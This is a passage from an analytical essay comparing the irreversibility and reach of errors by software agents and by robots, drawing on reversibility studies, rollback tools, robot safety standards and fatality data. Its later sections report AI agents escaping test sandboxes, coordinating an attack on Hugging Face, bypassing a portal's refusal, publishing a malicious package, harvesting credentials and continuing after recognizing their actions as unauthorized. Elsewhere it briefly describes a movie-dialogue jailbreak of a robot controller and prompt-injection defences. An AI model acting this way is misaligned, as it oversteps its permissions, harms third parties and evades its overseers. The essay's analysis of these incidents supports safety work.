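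The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made with Claude models. It reported that 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude itself classified each call, using the instructions and conversation around it. Anthropic checked the method against its internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the customers' data. Claude may have counted a deletion as permanent when the customer had a backup. It may also have missed a permanent effect because the command looked harmless, as with the database comparison that emptied a developer's website. It could not tell real work from tests either. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls belonged to security tests, and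 it doesn't know whether the financial trades in the sample took place.

The sample probably overrepresents work that is easy to undo. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control keeps the old versions of files. A job with hundreds of small file edits also adds far more calls to the sample than a short job that ends in a payment. All the calls came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields where mistakes matter more.

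Judging each call separately also doesn't show how many jobs include an irreversible step. Suppose that in every job an agent makes 99 calls to look into a complaint, then emails the customer an answer, which it can't undo. One percent of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes one. Even if irreversible calls were spread at random, and each call had a 0.8 percent chance of being one, a 50-call job would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33).

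At a rate of 0.8 percent, 1,000 calls include about 8 irreversible actions and one million include about 8,000. Not all of these actions are errors, since most emails to customers presumably go to the right person and say the right thing. Anthropic did not measure how many of the calls were mistakes. If one irreversible call in 200 were a mistake, a million calls would leave about 40 permanent errors, while 1,000 calls would probably leave none.

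The 0.8 percent figure still makes it less plausible that an agent's errors are typically harder to undo than a robot's. If agents made mistakes equally often in every kind of call, fewer than one mistake in a hundred would be irreversible. But most of a robot's movements are reversible too, because it can usually move its arm back. Without a similar count for robots, nobody can say whether agents or robots have the lower share of irreversible actions.

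### One tool in five

The higher figure comes from the registry that Waghmare and Sufi built to test their reversibility scale. It covers 536 tools, of which 333 only read information or otherwise change nothing. They classed 115 tools, or 21.5 percent, as R4, meaning irreversible. Those 115 make up 56.7 percent of the 203 tools that change something.

A registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent might have five tools, of which only the one that sends email is irreversible. That is 20 percent of its tools, but if the agent sends one email for every 124 other calls, only 0.8 percent of its calls are irreversible. Agents spend much of their time reading files and searching, so a large gap between the two figures is not surprising.

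This gap weakens a formula that Zhai and colleagues derive. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools whose effects either need no undoing or can be undone exactly. If the ratio is 0.75, they expect at least 25 of every 100 actions to be difficult or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses the tools with hard-to-undo effects at least as often as the others. An agent that reads fifty files before it sends one email uses them less often.

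The registry's basic label is also conservative because it reflects the broadest effect a tool can have. A tool that can run any database update is therefore labeled R4, even though saved copies of the old values can make such an update reversible.

The human check on these labels was weak. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI help, and one of them then reviewed 150 tools. He gave 148 ratings, but for 139 of them he approved an AI system's proposals in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, but he gave only two tools that rating. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Someone applying the same scale more strictly could therefore get a share well above 21.5 percent.

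### Is digital irreversibility a design choice?

Many digital actions are permanent because someone designed the tool that way. Railway's system used to delete a volume as soon as it received a program's request, and now it waits 48 hours. Banks could agree to make instant payments reversible for a day. Nobody can redesign bone so that a crushed hand recovers its earlier state. On this view, anyone who argues that software agents' errors can be harder to undo than robots' is mistaking poor engineering for a lasting difference between software and robots.

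Zhai and colleagues make the part of this objection that concerns software. They argue that only different tools, not a better model or planner, can make it easier to undo what an agent has already done. They recommend adding commands that compensate for earlier ones, making actions reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps. Engineers have worked on versions of all three.

### Saved versions and held actions

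A shell is a program through which people give a computer commands. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that accepts requests in ordinary language. Whenever a command changed a file, the shell would save the old version in a separate layer. The user could undo that command weeks later and keep the effects of later commands. Old versions take up disk space, so the shell would eventually have to discard the oldest ones.

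Restoring one file can still break something that depends on the newer version. If an agent installs two programs and the second needs the first, undoing only the first installation breaks the second. Gyawali and colleagues propose warning the user when two commands have changed the same file, but acknowledge that conflicts between programs are harder to detect.

Saved versions can't undo an action's effects on another organization's computers. The usual solution is staging, in which the agent fully prepares the action but a person must approve it before it happens. With delayed sending, as in an email program's "undo send" button, the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it in time.

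The shell in *NaSh* would block outside calls until the user allowed them. To avoid asking about each one, it would postpone a call and every step that depended on it, and ask only when it had nothing else left to do. In an example with four outside calls, the user would answer only one question.

Gyawali and colleagues also want outside services to offer an "undo" command for each ordinary command and to announce a deadline for using it. If a travel service booked a hotel that the customer could cancel for 48 hours and a flight that the customer could cancel for 24, it would promise that the customer could undo the whole trip for 24 hours. The researchers expect some services to reverse an action but keep the payment, and others to offer no undo at all.

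### Planned compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) describes a method for database jobs too long to run as a single transaction. Engineers split the job into short transactions that commit one by one, and write a compensating transaction for each in advance. If a travel program books a flight and a hotel but finds no rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveler may still owe a cancellation fee, so compensation may not restore the original state exactly.

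*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that adapt this method to language models. In SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating actions as it plans, and the system runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, divides each repair into limited batches and saves a checkpoint for each batch. Its Undo Agent keeps a list of the other agents' actions. The system keeps or reverses a batch based on a score for the severity of the fault.

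SagaLLM works only if a compensating action exists and the system can reconstruct the earlier state. Ding and colleagues point out that this approach fails when an action has an irreversible effect outside the system. They add that an agent restarted from a checkpoint may word a repeated request slightly differently, so a payment service that would ignore an exact repeat may pay twice.

Zhai and colleagues tested compensation for users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their program finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact undo. It reverses or compensates for the work from that point on, and the agent then continues from there. In 1,008 runs of tasks such as planning an event or a trip, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated, so the test doesn't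 show whether a real hotel would accept a cancellation.

### Refusing actions that have no way back

POLAR looks for a way back before the agent acts. For each kind of business, a person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1. An exact undo scores w, the person's confidence that the entry is right. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. An irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

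φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

The program refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the person is 90 percent confident in a cancellation that loses a tenth of the value. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the call goes ahead. If the loss were a fifth, the score would be 0.72 and the program would refuse the call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models that handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They also tested a simple method based on SagaLLM's list of compensating actions, but they do not present this method as a faithful copy of SagaLLM. The table shows how many models completed tasks better with each method than with no safeguard.

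| Simulated business | Better with POLAR | Better with the saga-style method |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 models | 4 of 6 models |
| Shop | 1 of 6 models | 1 of 6 models |
| Telephone company | 3 of 6 models | 2 of 6 models |

The four models that improved at the airline gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had done best there without a safeguard did worse with POLAR. At the shop, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times, and Kang and colleagues think it plausible that many of the requests it blocked at the shop were legitimate.

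The search for a way to undo an action may contribute little to the gains. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed so many entries that the program refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. These scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, because nobody labeled which blocked calls would have done damage.

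### How many systems can undo anything

Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, or about 6 percent. They searched specifically for such work, so they are unlikely to have missed most of it. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored data had been corrupted, or what resources it required.

The 27 also include three abilities: restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last is even rarer. Their survey covers research more than commercial products. The share has grown from none of the works before 2025 to 9.5 percent of those from 2026.

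These numbers weaken the objection as a claim about current errors, because nobody can undo an error with a tool that does not exist yet. The objection is stronger as a prediction. If most services adopt delays and saved versions, some kinds of permanent error may become rare, and the existence claim will depend more on errors that no design can reverse.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the clearest example of an error that cannot be undone, because neither saved versions nor an "undo" command can change what a reader knows. Staging can prevent a leak, but only if the system detects that an action would send information out.

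Even a request to read a web page can disclose information, because the address may contain private data, which the website's owner then receives. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions in text that an agent would read. In 29 runs where the attack succeeded, they could link it to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every change would have paused the agent at that action in only 18 of the 29 runs. A rule that also required approval for web requests once the agent had read any data would have paused it in all 29. Because the rules were tested on recorded runs, the results don't show whether a person would have refused approval.

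Gyawali and colleagues suggest tracking which files on the user's computer contributed to an outgoing request. The user could then see, for example, that a request to a weather service contained part of a private encryption key. This tracking would make staging more useful, but it would still have to work before the request went out.

Payments fall between deletions and disclosures. The people who run payment systems, not the agent's owner, decide whether a payment can be reversed.

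### The cost of waiting

Approval and delay also make agents less useful. Waghmare and Sufi applied the rule that covers web requests to 1,209 ordinary runs containing 8,761 calls. The rule would have required approval for 1,904 calls, more than one in five. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interruption.

Asking a person to approve only irreversible calls would be much less of a burden. At the rate in Anthropic's sample, they would have to approve 8 calls in 1,000 instead of about 217. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of work, but it supports the objection, since people can check irreversible calls if they are rare. Those calls must first be identified correctly, though, and the disagreements over the registry's labels suggest that this will be difficult.

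People also require approval less often as they get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users are still paying attention, since they interrupt it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Interrupting works well while an agent is editing files, because someone can restore them afterwards, but it is too late once the agent has sent an email.

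### Reversible robots

The objection also assumes that people can't control whether a robot's physical errors are reversible, which is only partly true. The owner of a household robot can buy plastic cups, which are less likely to break when dropped. Engineers can also rehearse a task in a simulator, although it won't contain every object in a real kitchen.

Programs can also learn to prefer actions they can reverse. Kang and colleagues mention several methods for machines that learn by trial and error. One estimates whether the machine could still get back to its starting state. Another learns which of two situations normally comes first. An unbroken glass comes before a broken one and never after it, so a program could learn that breaking a glass is irreversible. A third estimates the risk of reaching a situation from which the machine cannot recover. With methods like these, a robot might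 learn to put a glass in the middle of the table instead of at the edge.

These methods all work before the damage happens, as staging does for an email. If a software designer can take credit for a leak that staging prevented, a robot's designer can take credit for a collision that a slower arm avoided. Software therefore differs from robots for deletions, which a saved copy can reverse afterwards, but not for disclosures.

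Some tasks cannot be done reversibly. A kitchen robot cannot put an onion back together after chopping it, and a software agent cannot make people forget an invitation they have read.

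## What limits the harm one robot can do

Robots and software agents can both cause permanent harm, so the worst-case claim depends on how far the harm from each can spread. According to the opposing argument's third premise, one robot's reach limits the harm it can do. A robot's reach depends on where it can move and how hard it can hit or press, but also on what its movement might set off.

### Where a robot can move

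Before engineers install an industrial robot, they have to work out which parts of the floor it could enter. The main safety standard for this work is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. The committee responsible for that standard also wrote ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary that defines three spaces:

- The maximum space is everything that the robot's moving parts can sweep through, together with its tool and whatever it is holding.
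- The restricted space is the part of the maximum space that remains after engineers add limiting devices that the robot will not move past.
- The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses when it carries out its program.

Suppose a factory robot's arm can swing through a full circle. A metal stop confines it to half the circle, and its program uses only a quarter to move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. A programming error could send the arm anywhere in the half-circle, so a fence around only the quarter it normally uses would be too small.

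Part 1 of ISO's safety standard *Robotics* (2025), which deals with the robot itself, covers mechanical, electromechanical and software-based ways of limiting motion. A metal stop still works if the program is wrong, but a software limit depends on other code and sensors. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, this is why safety functions must meet stricter requirements than the rest of the control system.

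A robot arm that reaches 1.3 meters in every direction covers π × 1.3² ≈ 5.3 square meters of floor, about the size of a small bathroom. If that reach is measured only to the wrist, a tool and workpiece that stick out another 0.3 meters increase the area to about 8 square meters. Only a few people are likely to be working in either space.

Objects can land beyond a robot arm's reach. OSHA warns of parts that fly out of a failed gripper and of grinding wheels that break up. If an arm moving a part sideways at 5 meters per second lets go of it one meter above the floor, the part lands about 2.3 meters away, which is farther than the arm can reach but still a short distance.

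### Energy and force

The harm from a collision depends partly on kinetic energy, the energy that an object has because it is moving. For an object with mass m in kilograms and speed v in meters per second, the kinetic energy in joules is

E = ½mv²

A 20-kilogram robot part moving at 1 meter per second has 10 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar has when it hits the floor after falling one meter. A 2,000-kilogram car at 50 kilometers per hour, or 13.9 meters per second, has about 193,000 joules. The car's greater mass multiplies the energy by 100, and its greater speed multiplies it by about 193, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

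Slowing a robot down therefore makes a collision milder. OSHA's manual gives a limit of 250 millimeters per second while someone nearby is programming a robot by hand. At that speed the 20-kilogram part has about 0.6 joules of energy, one sixteenth of what it has at 1 meter per second.

A low-energy robot can still be dangerous. OSHA notes that robots able to lift only 3 kilograms can be used for very dangerous jobs. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers complete robot installations, contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

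Kinetic energy is also the wrong measure if the robot traps somebody, because its motors keep supplying energy after contact. If an arm pins a worker against a post and pushes with a force of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person, it does 500 × 0.1 = 50 joules of work over 10 centimeters. That is five times the kinetic energy in the first example, and the arm can keep pressing after that. OSHA describes an accident in which the back of a robot pinned a worker against a post.

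### Deaths and injuries at work

The best count of deaths comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which reports 41 in 26 years. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the written accounts in a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches to confirm that a robot had been involved.

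Of the 41 robots, 34 were stationary. In 32 cases, according to the accounts, the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-five people died after being caught in or compressed by running machinery, and only five died after being struck by an object or piece of equipment. Fatal accidents thus more typically involved trapping than a single blow, which is another reason not to judge a robot's danger by its kinetic energy alone.

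Somebody was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen of those accounts specified the work, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. In 1984, before the study period, a worker entered the cell around an automated die-casting system without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck the worker. OSHA describes a similar accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signaled that the robot could resume its program, and the robot hit the worker.

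A fence around the robot's restricted space protects everyone who stays outside. The limits on the robot's movement give much less protection to people who go inside for maintenance.

Layne counted deaths rather than accidents, so his total doesn't show how many people each accident harmed. The individual cases he describes each have one victim. In the first known US case, in 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker. The robot kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found the worker, and it killed nobody else in that time, which is good evidence for the premise.

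The number of deaths in the United States stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years. Over roughly the same time, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. These figures don't establish that robots became safer, because a death rate would require deaths and installations from the same place.

The total of 41 is also uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and stricter checks on which cases involved one may explain part of the difference. According to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, injury records have no standard codes for robots. Layne's search would have missed a death if the account called the robot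 only a "machine". The census also covers only work-related deaths, so it would leave out a passer-by killed by a robot on the street.

Robots injure people more often than they kill them. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 reported accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. More than 95 percent happened in manufacturing. Earlier studies in Sweden and Japan, which OSHA summarizes, found that many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair rather than normal operation.

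These studies consistently find that the typical victim is a factory worker close to the robot, often there to fix or adjust it. They are less useful for judging how often robots cause irreversible harm, because they count a bruise and an amputation each as one injury.

### Robots that travel

The area a wheeled robot can reach moves with it. In ISO's vocabulary, a mobile robot's maximum space can be everywhere it could theoretically travel. For a car, that might include every road it can reach before its battery or fuel runs out. A mobile robot's restricted space may depend on markers on floors and walls, or only on limits in its internal map. If the software gets the robot's position wrong, the robot may cross one of these limits without stopping.

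Few people are near a mobile robot at any moment, but it can endanger others as it moves. A car two meters wide traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers about 28 square meters every second, more than five times the floor area the 1.3-meter arm can reach. In a crowd with one person for every two square meters, the car could hit about 14 people in the first second, though the collisions would slow it.

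In 2018 a self-driving test car that Uber was operating in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. A person sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary and might have prevented the collision, but the car's computer was driving, so the accident fits the definition of a robot error.

In 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

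The Cruise accident shows a weakness in any definition that treats a robot's reach as ending when somebody or something stops it, because a stopped robot may start again. It also shows why the force behind a movement matters as well as its speed. A 2,000-kilogram car moving at 2 meters per second has only 4,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 2 percent of what it has at 50 kilometers per hour, but that low energy does not protect somebody trapped beneath it.

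Each of these cars could have traveled for miles, but each injured or killed only one person. Two accidents can't establish an upper limit, and the crowd calculation suggests that a worse accident is possible. Both accidents fit a weaker version of the premise, that a vehicle's own movement can harm only the people it reaches before it stops for good.

### Fires and stored hazards

A robot can do more harm than its own energy would allow if its movement releases energy from something else. OSHA warns that a broken hydraulic line can spray flammable fluid and start a fire, and that a robot not designed for use in flammable air can cause an explosion. The robot has to supply only a spark, and burning a liter of oil then releases more than 30 million joules, over 150 times the kinetic energy of the car.

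A fire started by a robot keeps spreading after somebody stops the robot. The number of people in danger then depends on the building, the materials inside it and how quickly the fire service arrives. An industrial plant can store far more energy than any robot carries, so even a small movement of the wrong valve could do more harm than a collision with a heavy robot arm.

*Implementation of a Sponge-Based Flexible Electronic Skin for Safe Human–Robot Interaction* mentions an accident involving a robot in an automated Amazon warehouse that sent 24 employees to hospital. The cause is more likely to have been a released substance than one robot striking 24 people in turn. If so, the robot's size would be a poor guide to how many people it could injure.

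Some robots also carry dangerous materials. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers got an AI system controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as movie dialogue. The researchers had to trick the system, so the test is evidence of what an attacker could do rather than of an ordinary error. But a robot can also drop a container of acid by accident, and the acid may spread beyond the reach of the robot's arm.

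Part 2 of ISO's safety standard leaves out many of these cases. It does not cover the hazards of mounting a robot on a mobile platform, working in potentially explosive surroundings, handling loads such as molten metal or acid, or giving the public access. Other rules may control those risks, but this standard's fences and limiting devices are mainly evidence about fixed robots with fairly safe loads, working where only trained adults can enter. The premise is strongest for those robots, and it would be a mistake to extend it to a robot carrying chemicals through a hospital.

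### How many people are hurt and whether they recover

Even where the premise holds, it concerns only how many people and things a robot harms, not whether they can recover or be restored. If a robot kills a technician inside its fenced cell, the fence may have protected the factory's other 199 employees, but the death is still irreversible. If a warehouse robot scratches 10,000 cardboard boxes and the company replaces them all, the damage is widespread but nothing that matters has been lost for good.

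The main objection to using reach in the argument is that an injury can be hard to undo even if the robot could not have reached anybody else. People who say that a robot's errors are hard to undo usually have such an injury in mind. Vijay Kumar, a robotics researcher quoted by Penn Engineering, warns that online safeguards are not enough for actions that involve "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects". His colleague George Pappas gives the example of a robot pouring hot water, which is harmless into a mug but not onto somebody's hand. The robot makes much the same movement and reaches no farther in the second case, yet a severe burn can leave a permanent scar.

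Defenders of the premise can reply that a robot's reach limits how much permanent harm one error can do in the worst case, even if none of the injuries heal. The total depends on the extent of the harm as well as its permanence. If an arm can reach at most three people, it can permanently injure at most three by hitting or crushing them. No comparable distance limits an email.

The reply works only if errors can be fairly compared by counting permanent losses, and they can't be if some losses are leaked phone numbers and others are deaths. The agent's reach can support the worst-case claim when both errors cause similar losses, such as damaged property, or when the agent's error also puts lives at risk. It doesn't support the typical-case claim.

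A robot's movement can harm only the people and things the robot touches, traps or hits with a thrown object before it stops for good. A fixed arm handling harmless parts can usually harm only one person, and at most a few. A vehicle can harm anyone in its path, which could be many people in a crowd. If a robot starts a fire or releases a poison, the number of people hurt depends on how far the fire or poison spreads rather than on the robot's reach.

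## What limits the harm one software agent can do

Distance doesn't limit a software agent. The harm it can do depends on which systems its credentials open, how much it does before somebody stops it, and whether its effects keep spreading afterwards. These limits contradict the opposing argument's fourth premise, which is that nothing limits one agent's harm as physical reach limits one robot's.

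### Credentials

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that a system checks before it carries out a request. If an agent's only credential lets it read one folder, it can't email anybody or delete anything, however bad its mistake. If the same agent had an administrator's password, the same mistake might delete every customer's account.

A credential may give access to more than its owner thinks, as PocketOS found when its agent deleted a database with a token meant for managing web domains. It may also let an agent find other credentials, because servers often store passwords for the systems they connect to. If a token gives access to a server that holds the passwords to ten databases, the agent can reach those databases too. A list of only the agent's initial permissions will not include them.

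### Actions before a stop

An error can continue until somebody notices it, so a rough estimate of an agent's activity is

actions before a stop = rate × time to notice

Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a second and a robot makes 300 moves an hour, rates chosen only for illustration. If somebody notices a fault in each after five minutes, the agent will have made 3,000 calls and the robot 25 moves.

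The estimate counts actions rather than harm. All 3,000 calls might edit the same file, and one backup would restore it. At the rate in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about 24 of the 3,000 would be irreversible. But a single call can delete a database or email ten thousand people, so a low count doesn't guarantee a small loss.

Ten calls a second is fast for an agent that runs on a language model, because the model usually has to generate text before each call. But the agent can go much faster by starting an ordinary program that repeats an action. A program of this kind at Knight Capital made about 1,500 trades a second.

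The example also uses the same five minutes for both machines, which can understate the harm from the agent. People nearby usually hear or see a robot hit something, whereas a leak can go unnoticed for months.

### Effects that spread after the agent stops

Stopping an agent doesn't stop other people from copying what it has released. Suppose an agent sends a private file to 100 people, and each recipient passes it on to R new people on average. If R is 0.5, the file reaches about 200 people (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). If R is 2, it reaches 3,100 after four rounds of forwarding and keeps spreading until it runs out of people who want it. The agent made the same error in both cases, but the second file spread further because it was more interesting.

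People can copy a published file very quickly. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) describes how a routine update accidentally made Claude Code's source code public, and developers copied roughly 512,000 lines of it within hours. The mistake was in a company's release process and wasn't made by an agent, but a file that an agent publishes could spread in the same way.

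### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in environments meant to be kept off the internet, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's production system. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages.

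OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack gives a real rate to compare with the illustrative one. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes its count of about 17,600 actions over some 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour, or about 14 every five minutes. Even if all of them fell within the two and a half days that the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, the rate would be about 290 an hour, slightly below the robot's in the example. The true rate was probably higher,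 because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and any bursts would have been faster than the average. Still, the attack grew large mostly because it went on for days.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The "time to notice" in the formula therefore has to include the time people take to decide what to do.

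According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent making 10 calls a second could make 18,000 calls in that time, while the whole group in the Hugging Face attack would have taken about 80 actions at its average rate.

Much of the damage was repairable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created on its own systems and began rebuilding a group of computers the agents had taken over.

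Nobody could restore the secrecy of the private code and data, but the known loss of customers' content was small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, counts five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests. The agents encrypted one private archive of test material before posting it on a public page, so a stranger who downloaded it probably learned nothing. But the archive's owner may have to write new tests if OpenAI's models have already seen the old ones.

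The agents also did less damage than their access would have allowed, so the damage understates what they could have done. They had gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's computers, which would probably have let them delete a great deal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

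### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access and should break into a fictional company. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environments.

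In four of the six runs, agents entered the same organization's systems and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious effect. In another run, an agent published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the agent obtained and used. In the remaining run, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

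The package is better evidence about a single agent than the Hugging Face attack. One run produced it without help from hundreds of others, and it affected organizations the agent had not selected, because their computers installed it. The library's automatic security system removed the package, which prevented further downloads but did not help the 15 systems that had already run it.

The affected organizations can replace their passwords and rebuild their systems once they know what happened. Anthropic tried to notify them on 27 July, although the earliest incidents dated from April, and three days later it still had not reached one of them. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. The runs had ended long before, so the formula would add no actions for those months, but the exposed credentials may have remained usable the whole time. The several hundred rows can't become secret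 again, but the harm may be slight if only Anthropic's staff have seen them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. One of its sources was a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. When the portal refused some requests, the agent got around the block and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

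ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. The company sent its notice to a public mailbox for disclosures. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and asked why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

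The public statements describe access to files rather than a loss of data, so there was probably little to restore. The government can rename the files and plans to move the statistics to a better-protected website, but it can't undo the disclosure of what the agent read. That disclosure hardly matters, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The harm stayed small largely because the portal was separate from Medicare's main system and held no records of individual patients. The same kind of intrusion can do far more harm when it reaches personal records. A 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank compromised the personal and health claims data of around 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail.

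### Errors and overreach

An agent that is allowed to send email makes an ordinary error when it sends a salary review to the wrong Maria. Most of the break-ins were different. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described the attack in their reasoning as unauthorized or outside their task, and then carried on. That looks like deliberate overreach, as far as "deliberate" applies to a program. The Medicare agent also worked around an explicit refusal.

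Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. In the run that produced the package, the agent noted early in its reasoning that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that everything was a simulation. This was closer to a factual mistake. In the four runs against one organization, the agents eventually recognized that the systems were real and continued anyway. In the last run, the agent stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

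The distinction doesn't affect whether anybody can undo the result, since a leaked record is public either way, but it matters a good deal for the claim about typical cases. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, developers had told the models to break into something and had removed safeguards that their customers' agents normally have. Even then, only about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed reached a real organization. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, it found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These are the companies' own figures. Overreach isn't confined to hacking tests, since the Medicare agent was only looking up statistics, but none of these incidents is a sample of everyday mistakes.

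The Hugging Face attack does not show what one agent can do alone. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached by itself, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The worst-case claim is about one agent, so the 15 systems that ran the package are stronger evidence for it than the 41 servers at Hugging Face.

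### How tightly software can confine an agent

An agent's reach has limits, so the fourth premise is false if it means otherwise. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a single server and used them to request wider access, but the system denied the request. Before publishing its package, Anthropic's agent tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. It then found a free email provider, so its lack of money limited it only partly.

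A spending cap can put a fixed limit on financial losses if it applies to total spending. If a card allows any number of purchases of up to $50 each, 3,000 mistaken purchases could cost $150,000. If the card holds $500 and has no credit, the agent can lose at most $500, however fast it buys.

Unless the sandbox fails, an agent in a sandbox with no connection to outside systems can ruin only copies of files. This confines the agent's harm more tightly than a fence confines a robot's, because the robot can still injure a technician who goes inside the fence.

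Both companies thought they had this kind of isolation. OpenAI's failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's didn't exist. An engineer walking around a robot's cell can see a missing fence panel, but an open network connection can go unnoticed for months unless somebody tests for it. A more capable model may also escape a sandbox that held its predecessor, whereas a better control program doesn't make a robot arm strong enough to break its fence.

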